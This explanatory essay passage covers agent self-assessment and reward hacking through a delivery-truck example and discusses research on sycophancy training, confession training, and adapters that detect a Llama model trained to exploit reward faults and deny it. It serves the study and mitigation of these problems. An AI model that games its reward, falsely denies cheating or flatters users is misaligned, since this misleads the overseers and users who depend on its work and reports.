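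None of these observations shows whether a flawed reward causes bad self-assessment. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this more directly by training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with people even when they are wrong. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to half a point for using confident language.

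Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, grouped its answers by confidence, and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The average gap was 10.3 percentage points, up from 9.7 before the training. If the training had made no difference, an increase at least this large would still have appeared about 38 per cent of the time. Despite the paper's title, the experiment showed no clear effect on calibration.

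The training may have been too weak to produce one. In two of three sample prompts, the original model had corrected the planted error, and Sahoo suggests that longer training or a stronger reward might have more effect. Statistically correcting the confidence figures reduced the gap to 4.2 points for the sycophantic model and 6.0 for the original one, so any harm from the training was not hard to repair.

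Sahoo measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the four possible answers. Those probabilities can stay the same while a model's wording becomes more confident, and the training had rewarded confident wording. A user who reads only the wording could therefore still be misled.

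## How to keep the standard independent of the agent's objective

A dispatcher who sets the threshold z* controls only one number. The truck's reward function can still determine what counts as a good result, and the results can still come from the truck's own model. Whether a competency standard is independent of the agent depends on what it measures, who supplies the data, whether the scores affect training or selection, and whether the agent can influence the event it forecasts.

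| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The standard measures outcomes such as deliveries, not reward | A truck passes by surrendering | A truck that underestimates the motorcycles forecasts deliveries that never happen |
| Someone other than the agent records the results | A wrong model makes a poor truck look good | A record of points lost confirms the surrendering truck's report |
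| Nobody trains or selects the agent by its score | A truck settles for a bare pass, or gambles to get one | A truck passes because its reward happens to favour the standard |
| The agent can't influence the event it forecasts | A truck fails on purpose to make its forecast come true | A truck accurately forecasts the wrong event |

An agent's forecast of its own performance cannot fully meet the requirement about influence, because the agent influences the event it is forecasting. A designer can remove the incentive to fail, for example with a non-hackable reward scheme, or ask the agent for a report after the task is over.

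### Ranking outcomes without the reward

Some studies of robot self-assessment set the standard in units of reward. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated each task 100 times and compared its rewards with a threshold of 0. It then gave its human partner a written statement of how confident it was of navigating to the goal, although it had calculated that confidence from reward.

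Generalised outcome assessment (GOA) avoids this by letting the evaluator rank the possible results. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a user who wants a task finished within 60 seconds, so that 45 seconds ranks above the threshold and 65 below it. The evaluator can also combine several kinds of outcome by sorting results into classes, numbered from worst to best. In the version that Israelsen and colleagues describe, z is the number of a class, P(z) is its probability and z* is the lowest acceptable class:

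U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over the classes from z* upwards

L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over the classes below z*

The extra 1 makes a result exactly at the threshold count as a pass. Without it, a truck that always exactly met the standard would have no score, because U and L would both be zero.

For the delivery truck on its 30-step route, the dispatcher might rank capture as 1, being still on the road at closing time as 2, late delivery as 3 and delivery within 35 steps as 4. The table uses a threshold of 3 and combines U and L in the same way as before, as (U − L) / (U + L). (Conlon and his co-authors, who developed GOA, report it on a scale from 0 to 1.)

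| What the truck does | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always surrenders | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Always delivers after 30 steps | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivers on time in 80% of runs, otherwise caught | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Delivers on time in 80% of runs, otherwise still on the road | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.78 |

Surrender now fails at any threshold above the lowest class, however many points it earns. But the ranking also involves a value judgement, because the formula treats the classes as equally far apart. If the dispatcher added a fifth class for early delivery, and all the deliveries in the third row were early, that truck's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.71 even though its driving hadn't changed. Still, the dispatcher can read and dispute a list of four classes more easily than a reward function.

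GOA doesn't stop an agent from gambling if the score becomes its objective. Suppose only on-time delivery is acceptable, so z* is 4. A truck that always delivers late scores −1. A truck that takes a short cut scores higher, at −0.93, even though it delivers on time in only 10 per cent of runs and gets caught in the rest.

### Checking the agent's predictions

The probabilities in GOA still come from the agent's own model. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested what happens when that model goes out of date. A simulated robot delivered cargo to one of three destinations across ground with craters that could break the robot and dust that made its movements less predictable. It calculated GOA for each destination and headed for the one with the highest score.

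While its map was correct, the robot made significantly more deliveries this way than by choosing a destination at random. In other trials, the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the map. In those trials, a robot that reassessed its options when it saw something unexpected made significantly more deliveries than one that kept to its first assessment.

The robot used the surprise index to measure how unexpected an observation was. The index is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. Suppose the map implies a 90 per cent chance of seeing no craters, a 7 per cent chance of one and a 3 per cent chance of two. Seeing one crater has an index of 0.03, which is below the trigger of 0.05, so the robot reassesses. Seeing none has an index of 0.10, so it carries on.

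This test was easier than a real road because the robot's model had the same rules of movement as the simulated world and lacked only the new positions of the obstacles. The surprise index also wouldn't expose a reward loophole, because the surrendering truck meets the gang where its model predicted, so nothing triggers a reassessment.

The robot broke the rule against selection when it chose its destination by its competency score, and it made more deliveries as a result. Selection by an outcome-based score can therefore help when the user wants those outcomes and the model is accurate.

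### Finding a fault in the reward

A dispatcher who counts deliveries will learn that the truck surrenders on long routes, but the truck will keep surrendering until someone corrects its reward. In FaMSeC, the indicator of alignment with user intent (I_A) should detect that the reward needs correcting. Its standard is the user's preferences, such as how the user would rank particular runs, so it doesn't depend on the written reward being correct, as the other indicators largely do.

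Comparing those preferences with the ranking implied by the reward could expose the surrender loophole, but it can't reveal damage to the doughnuts if the MDP's states don't record it. Two runs that differ only in the condition of the cargo are then identical in the model, so they earn the same return, and a questionnaire generated from the model would never include a choice between them.

Israelsen and colleagues say a coverage indicator should rise when a designer adds relevant states and fall when a designer removes them. It should also have the same value for every model that describes the task equally well. There are infinitely many such models, so the indicator can't simply compare the truck's model with one correct version.

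They haven't yet found a way to compute such an indicator, but speculate that language models could interview users about their goals. This would probably help, but users would mention only what they think of. A baker, for example, may not think of crumbs until a customer opens the box.

### Separate rewards for the task and the report

A report after the task is easier to reward than a forecast because the agent can't change a result that has already happened. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking so that it disclosed any violations in its latest response when asked.

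The model earns one reward for the task and another for the confession. The second reward depends only on whether the confession is honest. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line. They explain, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that a model can collect the reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving.

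Suppose a model cheats on a task and earns 1 point for it. The model earns 1 more point if it honestly confesses. It also earns 1 more if it falsely denies cheating, unless the grader catches the lie, which happens with probability q.

| Effect of confessing on the task reward | Total if the model confesses | Expected total if it denies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 − q |
| The model loses its task reward | 1 | 2 − q |

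A model gets more reward by confessing than by falsely denying if the confession reward is separate from the task reward and the grader catches some false denials. If the model loses its task reward when it confesses, it gets more by denying unless the grader catches every false denial.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's method, models seldom failed to admit misbehaviour. But the method doesn't discourage the misbehaviour itself. In the example, a model that honestly fails the task and says so earns 1 point, while one that cheats and confesses earns 2.

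The grader can also make mistakes. Barak and colleagues argue only that the honesty reward is less likely to be hacked than the task reward. A model can't confess to a violation it hasn't recognised, such as breaking a rule it misunderstood. The rewards stay separate only if nobody uses the confessions to choose between models. A developer who released whichever version confessed least often would favour versions that admit less as well as versions that behave better.

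Confession training changes the same weights that produce the model's answers, so it could in theory affect its other work. Dietz and colleagues instead put the reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights switched on only after the model has answered. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) trained to exploit invented faults in a reward system and to deny doing so. The model never admitted an exploit without the adapter, but with it the reviewer flagged 96.6 per cent of the responses that contained one and cleared 95.3 per cent of those that didn't.

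An ordinary copy of Llama flagged only 46.1 per cent of the exploits in the same responses, so the adapter seems to use information inside the trained model and not just the text. The adapter did almost as well (96.3 per cent) when its training examples left out reward hacking and related topics.

Dietz and colleagues trained each version once and reported the best of two to four prompts, so the figures may slightly overstate performance. Half the responses in the test contained an exploit. If only one in 100 did, and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, about 17 per cent of the responses it flagged would contain one.

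### Limiting how far the agent can optimise

Other methods leave the faulty reward in place and limit how much the agent can exploit it. They all rely on something the designer already trusts, such as a safe policy or a set of honest examples.

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the agent close to the base policy that their definition of reward hacking uses. They subtract a penalty from the written reward that grows as the agent's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence D, which is calculated from the two policies' shares of visits, μ for the agent and μ_b for the base policy:

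D = Σ μ² / μ_b − 1

Suppose the agent makes only one choice and always takes an action that the base policy takes once in 100 times. Then D is 99 and its square root is about 10. If the base policy takes the action once in 10,000 times, the square root is about 100, and if it never does, D is infinite. Using a human driver who never heads straight for the gang as the base policy would therefore rule out immediate surrender.

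Developers of language models commonly use a weaker penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, which would rise only from 4.6 to 9.2 between the same two cases. It also doesn't account for the states that actions lead to, and a single wrong turn can take a truck somewhere the base policy never goes. In all of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, which included traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training, penalising differences in visits led to better results under the intended reward. In some environments, the researchers found it hard to set the action-based penalty so that it prevented hacking but still let the agent improve.

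*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* shows how such a guarantee weakens as the agent moves away from the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the written and intended rewards under the base policy, and g the agent's gain in average written reward. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in intended reward is at least

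r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D − g²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee might change as follows:

| Gain in written reward (g) | Divergence (D) | Guaranteed gain in intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 30 | −0.35 |

The last agent has the highest written reward but may be worse than the base policy. The guarantee covers only agents that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits.

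The paper's method trains the agent against the worst intended reward that is compatible with the correlation r. In five environments, it gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is unsurprising because it optimises the worst case directly. Its average returns were also higher and steadier across a range of correlations, which is more persuasive. The designer still has to choose r without knowing the intended reward, and the choice matters because the strength of the penalty is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 1.73 when r is 0.5.

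*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives less weight to rewards when several estimates of an action's value disagree, or when human raters disagree about the action. It reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents in small grid worlds. The raters were simulated, and the method assumes that errors in the reward grow with disagreement. The truck's formula gives a definite number for every step and capture, so there might be no disagreement to reveal the surrender loophole.

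Opryshko and colleagues screen an agent's experiences before it learns from them. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, their method forecasts two policies, one trained with that experience and one without. It rejects the experience if the policy trained with it has a lower return by the agent's current estimates. If those estimates are within ε of the intended return, accepting an experience can't make the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε.

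In four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. They first needed a set of experiences free of hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this set in versions with the loopholes removed, which assumes that someone already knew where the loopholes were. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough, because they seldom triggered the faulty bonuses.

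The method suits loopholes that contradict what the agent has already learned, such as a switch that makes rocks valuable. It would probably miss the truck's loophole. A truck that had learned from ordinary short trips that each step loses 100 points and capture loses 1,000 would already predict a higher score from surrendering than from a 30-step delivery.

### When an independent standard becomes a target

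Suppose the dispatcher counts real deliveries, keeps the records and buys whichever truck does best. Suppliers will adjust their trucks to win, so a standard that was independent in the first year may become their objective by the fifth.

As with policies chosen by I_O, some of the winner's lead is luck. If 20 trucks each deliver 80 per cent of the time and the dispatcher tests each one on 50 trips, the winner will deliver on about 90 per cent of its trips on average. With 1,000 trips each, the winner will average about 82 per cent.

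Suppliers can beat chance on a reused test even if they never see its contents. Suppose trucks have to sit a road-sign exam with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A supplier submits 101 sets of random answers and learns only the total scores. The best set will get about 54 per cent. But if the supplier reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, then answers each question with the majority answer across all 101 sets, it will get about 60 per cent. On a new exam, the same method of answering would get about 50 per cent, because the supplier has learned only about the old exam. Even private test items, such as Gray Swan's, can leak information if developers receive enough scores.

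If a supplier has tuned its truck to the test routes, more trips on those routes won't correct this. The dispatcher needs new routes that include the lengths the truck will drive in service.

The harm in targeting a standard comes from what the standard omits, so the objection doesn't show that targeting is always harmful. A supplier that raises its delivery rate by building a truck that delivers more often has done what the dispatcher wanted. Fresh routes don't help with omissions, because a truck that crushes doughnuts on old roads will crush them on new ones, so the dispatcher has to start inspecting the boxes.

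### What fresh tests and later checks cost

A fresh test can require many trials when failures are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a truck's capture rate is below 5 per cent, the dispatcher needs 59 independent trips without a capture. A rate below 1 per cent requires 299 such trips, and a rate below 0.1 per cent requires nearly 3,000. Once a supplier has studied those trips and changed its truck, the dispatcher needs new trips.

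Checks after deployment use trips that the bakery would have made anyway, but customers suffer the failures until someone notices them. Suppose a truck crushes the doughnuts in 10 per cent of its deliveries. If the bakery inspects every box, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding a crushed one within 29 deliveries, about 3 of which will be damaged. If it inspects a random 5 per cent of boxes, it needs about 600 deliveries for the same chance, and about 60 of them will be damaged. Both approaches take about 30 inspections, so sampling delays the discovery without reducing the number of inspections needed.

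Deployment records also leave out the trips that the dispatcher cancelled. If a truck wrongly forecasts failure on certain routes, nobody will find out unless the dispatcher occasionally sends it anyway. A bakery can take that risk and wait for customers to complain about damaged goods. A hospital that sends transplant organs can't, so it has more reason to pay for thousands of test trips with an empty box.
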